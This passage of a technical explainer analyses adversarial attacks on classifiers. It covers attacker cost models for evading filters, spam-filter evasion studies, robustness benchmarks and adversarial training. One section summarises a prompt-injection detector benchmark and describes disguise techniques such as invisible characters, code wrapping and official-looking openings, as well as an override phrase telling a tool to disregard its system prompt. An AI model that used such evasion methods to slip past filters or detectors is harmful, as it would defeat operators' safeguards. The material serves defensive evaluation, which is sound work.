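The formula also suggests that hiding attacks were less likely to succeed in the parking-roof tests than they would be at higher speeds. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph but only 4 or 5 at 25 mph. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign during each one-second segment would succeed on 9% of drives at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph.

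The model still multiplies the segments' success rates as if they were independent, but a sticker that works in one segment may be more likely to work in the next. Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulator has a similar weakness, because it drops detections at random within each distance range. Long runs of missed frames, which an attacker needs to defeat a tracker, may therefore be more common on a real road than in the simulator.

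The SIB attack has a hiding version and a false-sign version. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the hiding version succeeded in 87% of frames, about three times the rate of the false-sign version. The model by Wang, Xie and colleagues reverses this ranking over a whole approach, with success rates of 45% for hiding and 88% for the false sign.

Tests on commercial cars support the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues report that their disguised posters succeeded 97% of the time on the sign-reading systems of two leading brands. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 6.7% for hiding attacks, because the patterns and test conditions differed. On a single detector at night, their stop-sign poster worked in only 48% of frames, but an attacker could still fool a car that keeps detected signs in memory, because a brief misreading would be enough.

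The same asymmetry affects defences. A defence can defeat a hiding attack by restoring the sign in just one segment, but to stop a false sign it has to reject the poster in every segment, unless a later check finds that the sign doesn't fit the scene.

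## Why do attackers choose one kind of perturbation over another?

Spammers who add specks to a picture and phishers who stretch a logo could in principle use the subtler methods from the research literature. A simple model explains why they might not want to. It assumes that an attacker picks the option with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = p × q × V − c

Here p is the chance that the input gets past the classifier, q is the share of the payload's value that survives the alteration, V is the value of an intact payload, and c is the cost of the alteration.

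In an invented example, an advertiser wants to post a banned picture on a platform. The advert is worth 100 to him if users see it intact. He can cover the picture in heavy noise, compute an invisible perturbation, or rebuild the advert from scratch, perhaps as a drawing.

| Option | p | q | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 47 |
| Computed invisible change | 0.9 | 1.0 | 60 | 30 |
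| Rebuilt advert | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5 | 37 |

The invisible change is the most likely to get through and does the advert no damage, but the advertiser still chooses noise because computing the invisible change costs too much. If the operator then publishes the model, the advertiser can practise on an exact copy, which cuts the cost of the invisible change from 60 to 5 and raises its expected gain to 85. The invisible change is the best option whenever it costs less than 43.

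If the advert's value, V, is above about 140, the computed change is the best choice even if it costs 60. The advertiser gains 50 by changing nothing if the filter misses half of all unaltered pictures.

### How the deployment affects the cost

For an attacker without a copy of the model, much of c comes from testing perturbations. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) estimates this for an attacker trying to get sexual images past a filter on the social network X. It gives X's limit as 2,400 posts a day per account and assumes that X bans an account after 10 violations. An attacker who searches for a perturbation by posting one version after another would lose the account after about 20 posts, which implies that the filter flags about half of them.

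At that rate, a search with 1,000 posts would use up 50 accounts. If an account costs 1, that is 50 of the 60 in the example. Some attack methods put avoiding flagged posts above everything else, but they may need millions of unflagged posts for every hundred flagged. At 2,400 posts per account, a million posts would take 417 accounts.

The formula leaves out what an attacker loses when the classifier catches him, such as an established account or his freedom. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes a cautious type of attacker who holds back because detection would hurt him badly. We can account for this loss by subtracting (1 − p) × L, where L is its size. If L is 100, noise and the rebuilt advert each yield 7, and the computed change yields 20. An attacker with a lot to lose may therefore pay for a subtler perturbation than a spammer with disposable accounts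 needs.

Making one perturbation harder can reduce an attacker's expected gain only to what his next-best option offers. If the platform blocked every noisy picture, the advertiser would rebuild his advert and still expect to gain 37. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) similarly models phishing as a search for the sequence of changes that gets a page past the detector with the least effort, so evasion stays easy as long as any easy sequence remains. The phisher in this model can only remove suspicious features, and a more capable one would do at least as well.

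### How different attackers produce a mix

Attackers differ in what they sell, what they know and what they can lose, so their numbers differ and a classifier can face more than one kind of perturbation. Suppose 100 advertisers each post one picture. Most are like the one above, but 20 have small print that noise would obscure, which lowers q for noise to 0.5, and 10 have adverts worth 200.

| Advertisers | Noise | Computed change | Rebuilt advert | Choice |
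|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ordinary | 47 | 30 | 37 | Noise |
| 20 with small print | 29 | 30 | 37 | Rebuilt advert |
| 10 with adverts worth 200 | 95 | 120 | 79 | Computed change |

The classifier would receive 70 noisy adverts, 20 rebuilt ones and 10 with computed changes. On a platform where most adverts have small print, rebuilt adverts would be the most common. If the operator published the model and all 100 advertisers knew how to compute the changes, they would all use that method.

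An operator rarely knows these numbers. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) models this by giving each person their own cost of changing their input. The operator sets a rule, sees how the next person responds and adjusts the rule. The paper measures the operator's success by comparing its total errors with those under the best single rule, chosen in hindsight, for the same people.

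### When the attacker knows the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between an operator and a spammer. Each feature the spammer changes has a cost, and these costs add up. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than he would gain. The costs include lost sales, so he won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells his product.

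The filter in their experiments is naive Bayes, a standard method that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in other mail, then adds up the scores. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows all these scores. The operator, in turn, knows the spammer's costs and can improve the filter by working out where a disguised message came from:

P(seeing message m, given spam) = the total probability of all original spam messages that the spammer would send as m

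For example, the original filter may score a message with a few sales phrases and a row of linguistics terms as innocent. But if that message is the easiest way to disguise a common spam message, the improved filter classifies it as likely spam.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word he added or replaced. In another version, he lost 0.1 points for each added character.

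| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words with up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the improved filter missed no more spam than the ordinary one had missed before the attack. Substituting synonyms did less damage to the ordinary filter but was harder for the improved one to handle. These results apply when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as delivering spam.

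The improved filter has two advantages that a real one might lack. It is built with exact information about how much the spammer wants to avoid each change to a message, and the spammer doesn't expect the filter to account for his changes. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding in the word-adding game, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that spammers added in one round became typical of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then stopped being typical of spam, and spammers went back to them.

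### When the attacker can only send test messages

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. In their version, the attacker can submit any message to the filter and see whether it gets through. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. His cost depends on how far he departs from his ideal message:

cost = a₁ × |change to feature 1| + a₂ × |change to feature 2| + …

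The weights a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how much each change hurts the attacker. For instance, removing the product's name from an advert would hurt the attacker more than removing most other words.

The cost function can determine the form of the perturbation. If a classifier adds up weighted features and each feature can take any value, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to cost. The four-pixel classifier from earlier had weights of 1, −2, 3 and −1. If all pixels cost the same to change, the attacker darkens the third. If the third costs four times as much as the others, perhaps because it shows part of a phone number, the attacker brightens the second.

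Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can get as close as he likes to the lowest possible cost in this case, and that the number of test messages he needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, and all changes cost the same, he can find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum without reconstructing the filter. He starts with a message the filter accepts and works back towards his own. At each step he removes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with one, and he keeps the result if it still gets through.

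One experiment tested attacks on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, another method that adds up word scores. The attacker could add or disguise words from a list.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost compared with the minimum | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 14% higher | 261,000 |
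| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 11% higher | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 17% higher | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 11% higher | 10,000 |

The table leaves out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker couldn't start because he found no single word that changed the result.

Lowd and Meek's cost function counts only the changes to the message and leaves out the test messages the attacker must send. The shorter word list reduced the number of test messages by about 90%, but the attacker had to change between 2 and 11 more words at the median. In the gain formula, he accepts a lower q in return for a lower c. Even 10,000 test messages would be too many for most of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey. But Lowd and Meek did not design their method to save test messages, and they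 say that knowledge of the subject could reduce the number significantly.

### When the operator publishes the rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who may then change their input. The Contestant need not be malicious. The paper's main example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can improve their child's chances of admission by buying books that nobody reads.

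The Contestant makes a change if it wins him acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. Suppose admission is worth the price of 100 books to every family, and the school wants pupils from homes that originally had more than 200 books. It should publish a threshold of 300. A family that started with 201 books will buy 99 more, but a family that started with 200 won't buy the 100 it needs, because they would cost as much as admission is worth.

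This works because the cost is separable, meaning it depends only on the difference between a value assigned to the new input and a value assigned to the old one. Hardt and colleagues prove that for separable costs, the Jury can efficiently find a classifier that is almost as good as possible, and which is always a threshold on the value of the new input. For spam, they define the cost of a change as the usefulness the message loses, as when a spammer removes a link to malware. The best filter then judges messages by how useful they would be to a spammer and ignores wording he can change without making them less useful.

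For general cost functions, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats the general problem as intractable and studies classifiers that are only locally optimal. Separable costs are also a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they require changing one input into another to be free in at least one direction, for any two inputs, and calls this unrealistic. For example, a spammer with two equally persuasive adverts still has to do some work to turn either into the other.

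Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumptions about how hard gaming is were inaccurate.

The higher threshold costs honest people money, since the family with 201 books deserved a place but still had to buy 99 more. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, show that stricter boundaries of this kind benefit the institution at other people's expense. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies conditions under which hiding such a classifier increases its errors. In the school example, a deserving family that doesn't know about the threshold won't buy the books, so the school will turn it away.

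This argument for publishing depends on honest people changing their inputs in response. People who send ordinary holiday photos don't adjust them to suit a platform's filter, so publishing the filter's model mainly helps the advertiser.

### Is a robust model worth its cost?

Attackers' preference for low-effort methods also affects what operators should spend on defence. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily fool. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

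They compare the two kinds of model with a break-even calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and r the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than

A × r

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate, even before counting the extra cost of training.

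The result changes greatly if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the largest acceptable loss becomes

A × r × k / (1 − r + r × k)

| Cost of an error on an attack, compared with an ordinary error | Accuracy the robust model needs |
|---|---|
| The same | 94% |
| 10 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 47% |

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not if a fraudster has already moved the money abroad. They still expect most companies to face few attacks, because someone with enough access for a white-box attack usually has an easier option. For example, a criminal who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

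They also reviewed eight well-known cases, mostly from a public collection kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Three concerned leaked or copied data, and the other five involved fooling a classifier.

| Target | Method | Remedy that Raff and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Adding text from the product's list of trusted files to malware | A robust model, as one of the few workable defences |
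| Proofpoint spam filter | Practising on a copy, built from data that the filter left in emails | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
| Face recognition | Wearing a printed pattern on a hat | Cropping out the pattern, which is conspicuous anyway |
| Chinese government tax system | Animating stolen photographs with deepfakes | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Voice identification | Playing a computed sound while speaking | Accepting calls only from registered phones |

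Only the tax fraud was a crime committed for profit, and it brought in $77 million. The fraudsters imitated other people's faces, so they didn't need a faint perturbation. The conclusion about Proofpoint is less certain than the others because it relies on the company's own response to the attack.

Other measures can make an attack more expensive or less likely to succeed. Raff and colleagues suggest asking users for a credit card before they can submit anything, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model every few months. They also recommend checking a random sample of decisions to estimate r.

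Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, for companies that supply models to other businesses, and for governments, whose opponents include other states. A robust model is also more useful when attackers have stolen the model or can take it apart on their own computers, as with antivirus software. In the version published in 2025, they stress that their ratings describe an average company and don't rule out an attack on any particular one. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than on measured attack rates, so a company that knows its own rate should use that instead.

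### Could automation make computed perturbations cheaper?

The case against robust models depends on attackers having easier options than attacking the model. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. Automation could make this happen sooner by lowering c.

The closest recent evidence is about software flaws. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to use it. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so criminals concentrate on popular software. If language models lower the cost, less popular programs become worth attacking. The same reasoning would apply to a small platform's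 filter, but the paper does not measure the cost of fooling classifiers.

The advertiser's choice also depends on how many adverts one perturbation works on. If a single computed perturbation worked on two adverts, he would gain 2 × 90 − 60 = 120 from the pair, against 94 from making both noisy. Spreading the cost this way could make the computed change worthwhile even if c didn't fall, as long as the platform didn't learn to recognise the pattern.

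But automation makes other methods cheaper too. Suppose an image generator can rebuild the advert for 1 instead of 5 and preserve 90% of its value instead of 60%. The rebuilt advert would then yield 62, and the computed change would have to cost less than 28 to beat it. Automation also doesn't remove every cost. If 50 of the original 60 goes on replacing banned accounts and automation eliminates the other 10, the computed change yields 40, still less than the 47 from heavy noise.

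## How can a classifier be tested across environments and kinds of perturbation?

A classifier may perform well on noisy images but poorly on computed perturbations, and its performance on both may drop at a new site. Researchers use four main test designs to measure these differences.

### Four test designs

In one design, researchers train the classifier on data from some hospitals, cameras or months and test it on others, often repeating the test with a different site left out each time. The result estimates accuracy at a new site of the same general kind. A random split would usually overestimate that accuracy, because near-copies of an input, such as the many variants of one picture that spammers posted on the Chinese platforms, can end up in both the training and test data. Splitting by site shows how much accuracy falls but not why, because a new site may differ in lighting, equipment,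 users and attackers at once.

A graded test isolates the effect of one kind of alteration. Researchers take images with known labels, add fog, for example, at increasing strengths, and record the classifier's accuracy at each strength. Because only the fog changes, it accounts for any loss of accuracy. The results estimate how quickly accuracy falls as fog thickens, but the operator has to find out separately how foggy the site is.

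Researchers can also hold out kinds of perturbation. For example, they can train the classifier on pictures with stickers and blur, then test it on pictures with a brick texture, which it has never seen. This estimates how well the classifier will handle an attacker's new perturbation, as long as that perturbation resembles the ones used in training about as closely as the held-out one does.

The last design computes an attack against the model itself, for instance with the gradient methods described earlier. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be wrong on an input, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy within the limit. If one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on 25, with 15 images in common, together they fool it on 40, and the bound falls from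 70% to 60%. Researchers therefore combine several attacks. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares a new attack with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that runs for 100 steps with five restarts.

### Google's benchmark of image obfuscations

Stimberg and colleagues modelled 22 obfuscations on methods that people use to upload banned pictures. They held out some kinds of perturbation because these people tend to reuse known tricks and combine them.

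| Kind of obfuscation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour change | 4 | Inverting the colours of alternate stripes |
| Transformation | 6 | Twisting the image into a swirl |
| Composition | 4 | Pasting a shrunken copy onto another photograph |
| Overlay | 5 | Covering the image with a grid of faint icons |
| Machine-learning method | 3 | Redrawing the image in the style of a painting |

The images come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Strong obfuscation makes it hard even for people to tell dog breeds apart, so the researchers merged 207 of the classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and clock. For each obfuscation, they searched for the settings that most reduced an existing model's accuracy, then looked at 50 altered images. If they couldn't recognise the broad class of three or more images, they tried weaker settings.

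They use 19 obfuscations for training and hold out three. One of the three lays a coloured pattern over a grey version of the image. Another divides the image into triangles and reduces the contrast by different amounts. The last places the image at an angle inside another photograph, such as on a phone screen. They score each model by its worst-case accuracy over these three, to imitate a user who can try several obfuscations and needs only one to work.

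The first version of the paper reports 33 models that other people had already trained, and the later version reports 38, including the CLIP family, which learned from captioned pictures. The best model, the vision transformer ViT-B8, had a worst-case accuracy of about 62%, meaning it classified that share of images correctly under all three obfuscations. Models of this kind are almost perfect on unaltered images. Its average accuracy over the three obfuscations must lie between about 62%, if it failed on the same images every time, and about 87%, if it never failed on the same image twice.

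Some of the altered images may be unrecognisable, so 100% is not a realistic target. To estimate a realistic one, Stimberg and colleagues counted an image as correctly classified if either of two strong models got it right, which raised the score to 80%. Combining all 38 models in this way raised it to 95%, but with that many models some will be right by chance. They conclude that a single model could realistically score over 80%.

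Vision transformers trained on the 19 obfuscations reached more than 90% accuracy on each of them. Training helped much less on the held-out obfuscations, where a ResNet-200, a large network of an older type, did worse after training on all 19 than bigger models trained on none of them. An operator who tests a filter only on tricks from its training data would therefore greatly overestimate how well it handles new ones.

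In norm-bounded adversarial training, a program computes small perturbations during training and the model learns to label the perturbed images correctly. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, this method reduced accuracy on the held-out obfuscations. But it made models that otherwise saw only unaltered images significantly better at 7 of the 19 training obfuscations, so the experiment doesn't show that the method is useless against every visible change.

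The choice of held-out obfuscations also affects the scores and can change which training method seems best. For most model families, the three held out here are among the hardest of the 1,540 possible sets of three from 22. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of an image during training, is one of the strongest methods against accidental corruption. It helped a lot with the low-contrast triangles but not with images placed at an angle in another photograph.

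The benchmark excludes attacks that need the model's output, so that everyone can use the same fixed set of images. It also does not measure false alarms, because every image belongs to one of the 16 classes. When the researchers tried a looser scoring rule, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five, one CLIP model reached 87.6%. A filter that blocked every picture with a banned class in its top five would miss less, but it would also block many harmless pictures, and the benchmark would not count those errors.

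### Tests of newer image classifiers

Later studies use different images and alterations, so their results can't be compared directly with the 62%. *Old Tricks, New Models* provides the strongest evidence that simple transformations still break commercial moderation. It compares three services on pornographic images under seven transformations, then tests one of them, OpenAI's omni-moderation, on more kinds of harmful content and at different transformation strengths.

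Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, tested whether three newer open models that accept both images and text could identify private pictures without being trained for that task. Milder damage from compression, lighting changes and random noise had little effect on the models, but they were less accurate and much slower than small models built for the task.

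A test also needs to show whether a classifier misses disguised content because of the disguise or because it cannot recognise the content at all. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tests six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial, on 1,571 pictures in which an image generator has hidden a hateful message or symbol. It also tests them on the 62 undisguised messages and symbols used to make the pictures. If a classifier misses an undisguised symbol, its error on the disguised version is weak evidence that the disguise works.

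### When the best model depends on severity

Standard filters can imitate noise or blur at any strength, but heavy snow is harder to imitate. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to test classifiers on 14 changes at graded strengths. Six are weather conditions, such as snow and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons and tattoos. They trained a small add-on to the generator for each change in each of 100 ImageNet classes. Turning up a snow add-on makes the snow heavier while keeping the object and layout roughly the same. They tested more than 40 classifiers at five add-on strengths, from 0.5 to 2.5.

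A generator can also produce an image without the object, and misclassifying that image doesn't show a weakness in the classifier. The researchers therefore built an automatic filter to remove such images. On a human-labelled sample, it removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. The good images that the CLIP filter removed tended to be difficult, so using it made a classifier look more robust than it was.

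The table gives the accuracy of three of the models, averaged over the 14 changes. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small local patterns, and the CLIP model is a large vision transformer.

| Strength | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| 1 | 89% | 92% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
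| 2.5 | 72% | 79% | 82% |
| Average over all strengths | 85% | 89% | 86% |

CLIP ranks last in the mildest conditions but first in the most severe, so it is the better choice where conditions are severe. Anyone who looked only at the average would choose ConvNeXt-B, as would an operator whose cameras rarely meet bad weather.

Another common summary would also favour CLIP. It adds up the accuracy that a model loses at each strength and divides this by the same total for AlexNet, an early network. Lower is better, and CLIP scores 0.23, ConvNeXt-B 0.69 and ResNet-50 0.95. The measure does not account for each model's starting accuracy, so a model can score well and still make more mistakes than other models in most conditions. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several strengths instead of a single number.

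As images became more like paintings, a standard vision transformer went from doing better than the other architectures to doing worse, but the ranking stayed the same as images became more like cartoons. Reducing the contrast of ordinary photographs produced similar reversals, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. For snow, the failure points were spread over the whole range of strengths. For cartoons, most were at about 1.5, possibly because the models began to label the pictures "comic book", an ImageNet class.

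Failure points would also be useful against an attacker who can choose the strength of an alteration, although these tests involve no attacker. Suppose a filter first misses a banned picture at strength 1.5. If viewers can still recognise the picture at 2.5, the attacker has a wide range of usable settings. If they can't recognise it beyond 1, that alteration is no use to the attacker.

A classifier may be more accurate on generated images of bad weather than on real ones. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and tested it on images with generated weather. Its accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a weather strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2, but it remained higher than on real photographs taken in bad weather. They think those photographs were harder because they also differed in quality, size and noise. Generated images are therefore better for measuring the effect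 of snow alone, while real photographs are better for predicting accuracy at a snowy site.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Tests of filters also need to cover harmless inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its operator's instructions. The text may come from a user or be hidden in a web page the model reads. A detector checks each text before it reaches the model and blocks any it classifies as an attack.

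The main dataset has 35,000 texts, split so that all paraphrases of one original fall in the same part. Four further sets test particular weaknesses:

- 1,472 harmless look-alikes, which discuss security, system prompts or similar subjects without trying to manipulate the model.
- 405 attacks disguised with digits for letters, look-alike characters or invisible characters.
- 2,000 texts from medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks.
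- 1,998 reformatted texts, half of them attacks. Some are wrapped in computer code, some buried in other text and some given an official-looking opening.

Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors in the table themselves and tested the other four as published. The F1 score combines the share of blocked texts that are attacks with the share of attacks the detector blocks, and a perfect score is 1.

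| Detector | F1 on ordinary test data | Harmless look-alikes blocked | Disguised attacks caught | Reformatted harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 0.988 | 38% | 99% | 81% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 99% | 78% |
| Weighted word counts | 0.966 | 41% | 97% | 79% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 22% | 91% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18% | 48% | 22% |
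| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15% | 32% | 33% |

The published detectors were not trained on this data, and their thresholds were not tuned to it, so the table doesn't compare them fairly with the first three. But it does show that a detector can have a high F1 score and still block many harmless texts that look like attacks. DeBERTa-v3-FT has the best F1 score and blocks only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts, yet it blocks 38% of the look-alikes.

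Shire and Kim wrote 600 of the look-alikes to be as confusing as possible and took the other 872 from public collections, selecting those by topic rather than by whether a detector had flagged them. DeBERTa-v3-FT blocked 48% of the written ones and 31% of the public ones. Neither figure predicts the rate of false alarms in use, which depends on how often an application's users discuss these topics, so a security software company would have more reason to worry about false alarms than a recipe site.

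Part of the problem is vocabulary. A simple keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the look-alikes. The detector based on word counts put the probability of attack at 72% for a request to explain the risk of a phrase that tells a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem for the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while blocking at most 10% of the public look-alikes. With F1 at that level, the lowest share DeBERTa-v3-FT could block was about 23%. In one training run, it gave 32% of all the look-alikes a probability of attack above 0.9, so these were not borderline cases.

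Shire and Kim added 419 harmless look-alikes to the training data, written in a similar way to those in the test. The share of written look-alikes that DeBERTa-v3-FT blocked then fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the share of public ones barely moved, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A test with only written examples would have made the problem look fixed.

A single score can also combine opposite failures. In programming texts, DistilBERT caught 44% of attacks and blocked 3% of harmless texts. In legal texts, it caught 99% of attacks but blocked 25% of harmless texts, although this last figure varied widely between training runs. An operator would need to respond differently to missed attacks than to wrongly blocked customers.

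When attacks are rare enough, most of the texts that DeBERTa-v3-FT blocks are harmless, even though it blocks only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts. Shire and Kim calculate that if one text in ten is an attack, 89% of blocked texts are attacks. If one in 1,000 is, the figure drops to 7%.

The high scores on disguised attacks warrant more caution because the training data contained the same three kinds of disguise and the attackers in the test never adapt to the detector. The test therefore measures how well detectors handle known disguises. The results on image obfuscations suggest that detectors could do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

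### Average error or worst-case error?

An operator with error rates for several perturbations has to combine them somehow to choose between classifiers. One option is to weight each rate by how common the perturbation is in the deployment:

R = Σ P(a | context) × R_a

Here R_a is the error rate under perturbation a, P(a | context) is the share of inputs in this deployment with that perturbation, and Σ adds up the results for every perturbation. The shares depend on how much each method costs attackers and how much they gain from it, as with the 100 advertisers. Another option is to judge each classifier by its highest error rate.

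In an invented example, an operator compares two classifiers on altered inputs.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under noise | 10% | 20% | A |
| Error under rotation | 40% | 15% | B |
| Error under computed attacks | 5% | 60% | A |
| Average with 60% noise and 40% rotation | 22% | 18% | B |
| Average with 20% noise, 10% rotation and 70% computed attacks | 9.5% | 47.5% | A |
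| Worst single perturbation | 40% | 60% | A |

B is better on a platform where people only add noise and rotate pictures. But if computed attacks made up more than about 7% of the altered inputs, and the rest kept the same proportions, A would be better. An operator who isn't sure their share is below 7% can't rely on the average to choose between A and B.

The weighted average is appropriate when the operator can measure the mix of perturbations, the mix changes slowly, and the harm depends on the total number of errors. Accidental corruption often meets these conditions, since a classifier's poor performance in fog doesn't make fog more common. The worst case is appropriate when attackers can easily switch methods, when nobody knows the mix, or when a single successful attack does great harm.

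The worst case depends on which perturbations are on the list. If nobody who uses the platform can carry out a computed attack, including it leads the operator to choose A and accept an error rate of 22% instead of 18%. Leaving out a method that attackers can use can understate the worst-case error. The list should therefore include the methods that attackers in that deployment could plausibly use, even if they haven't used them yet.

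Stimberg and colleagues score each image by its own worst case, which is stricter than using the single perturbation that causes the most errors overall. Under their rule, A's error would be between 40% and 55% and B's between 60% and 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap. This suits a platform where a user can upload the same picture repeatedly with different perturbations. It is too harsh for an office gate, where each attempt requires a trip and may alert a guard.

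The shares in the example cover only altered inputs. To compare classifiers on everything they receive, the operator should count "no alteration" as one more value of a. If only 1% of inputs are altered, B's advantage of 4 percentage points shrinks to 0.04 points overall. If all errors are equally serious, B would lose that advantage if it made 0.05 points more errors on unaltered inputs.

Weights affect measured accuracy even where researchers don't present them as a choice. Stimberg and colleagues give each of their 16 classes equal weight, although dogs and birds supply most of the images. Under this weighting, the best CLIP model has a worst-case accuracy of 55.5%, which falls to 28.8% when every image counts equally, probably because the model does badly on one of the largest classes.

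Other measures fall between the average and the worst case. Robey develops training methods for two of them, one for perturbations and one for environments. The one for environments uses a quantile, the error rate that a chosen share of environments stay at or below. Suppose a classifier's error rates at ten sites are 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 7%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 40%. The average is 10.5%, the worst case is 40%, and the quantile for a 90% share is 12%, since nine of the ten sites are at or below it. A company choosing a classifier for many similar shops might reasonably use the 12% figure and handle the outlier separately, but the owner of the shop with the 40% error rate would want to know the worst case.

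## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others and to new environments?

Robustness carries over only partly. Training a classifier on one kind of attack usually protects it well against that kind and less well against similar ones. It can also make the classifier more vulnerable to very different attacks. Moving to a new environment weakens the protection further.

### How adversarial training works

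Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier more robust to perturbations. It repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training inputs. For each one, search within a chosen limit for the perturbation that most increases the loss of the current model.
2. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs, keeping their original labels.
3. Take another batch and search again, since the old perturbations may no longer fool the changed model.

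If θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the aim is to

choose θ to minimise the average, over the training inputs, of the largest L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This formula does not reward the model for coping with perturbations outside the limit, and the model may get worse at them. The four-pixel classifier from earlier assigns label A when x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ is above zero, and changes of 0.1 per pixel can lower this score by 0.7. Training against such changes favours smaller weights. Suppose it produces a classifier that computes 3x₃ − 1, whose score the same attack can lower by only 0.3.

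| Image | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.4 (A) | 0.8 (A) |
| Worst change of up to 0.1 per pixel | −0.3 (B) | 0.5 (A) |
| Every pixel darkened by 0.3 | 0.1 (A) | −0.1 (B) |
| Third pixel turned black | −1.4 (B) | −1.0 (B) |

The retrained classifier resists the small changes but fails when the whole picture gets darker. The original classifier subtracts some pixel values from others, so most of the effect of uniform darkening cancels out.

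### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

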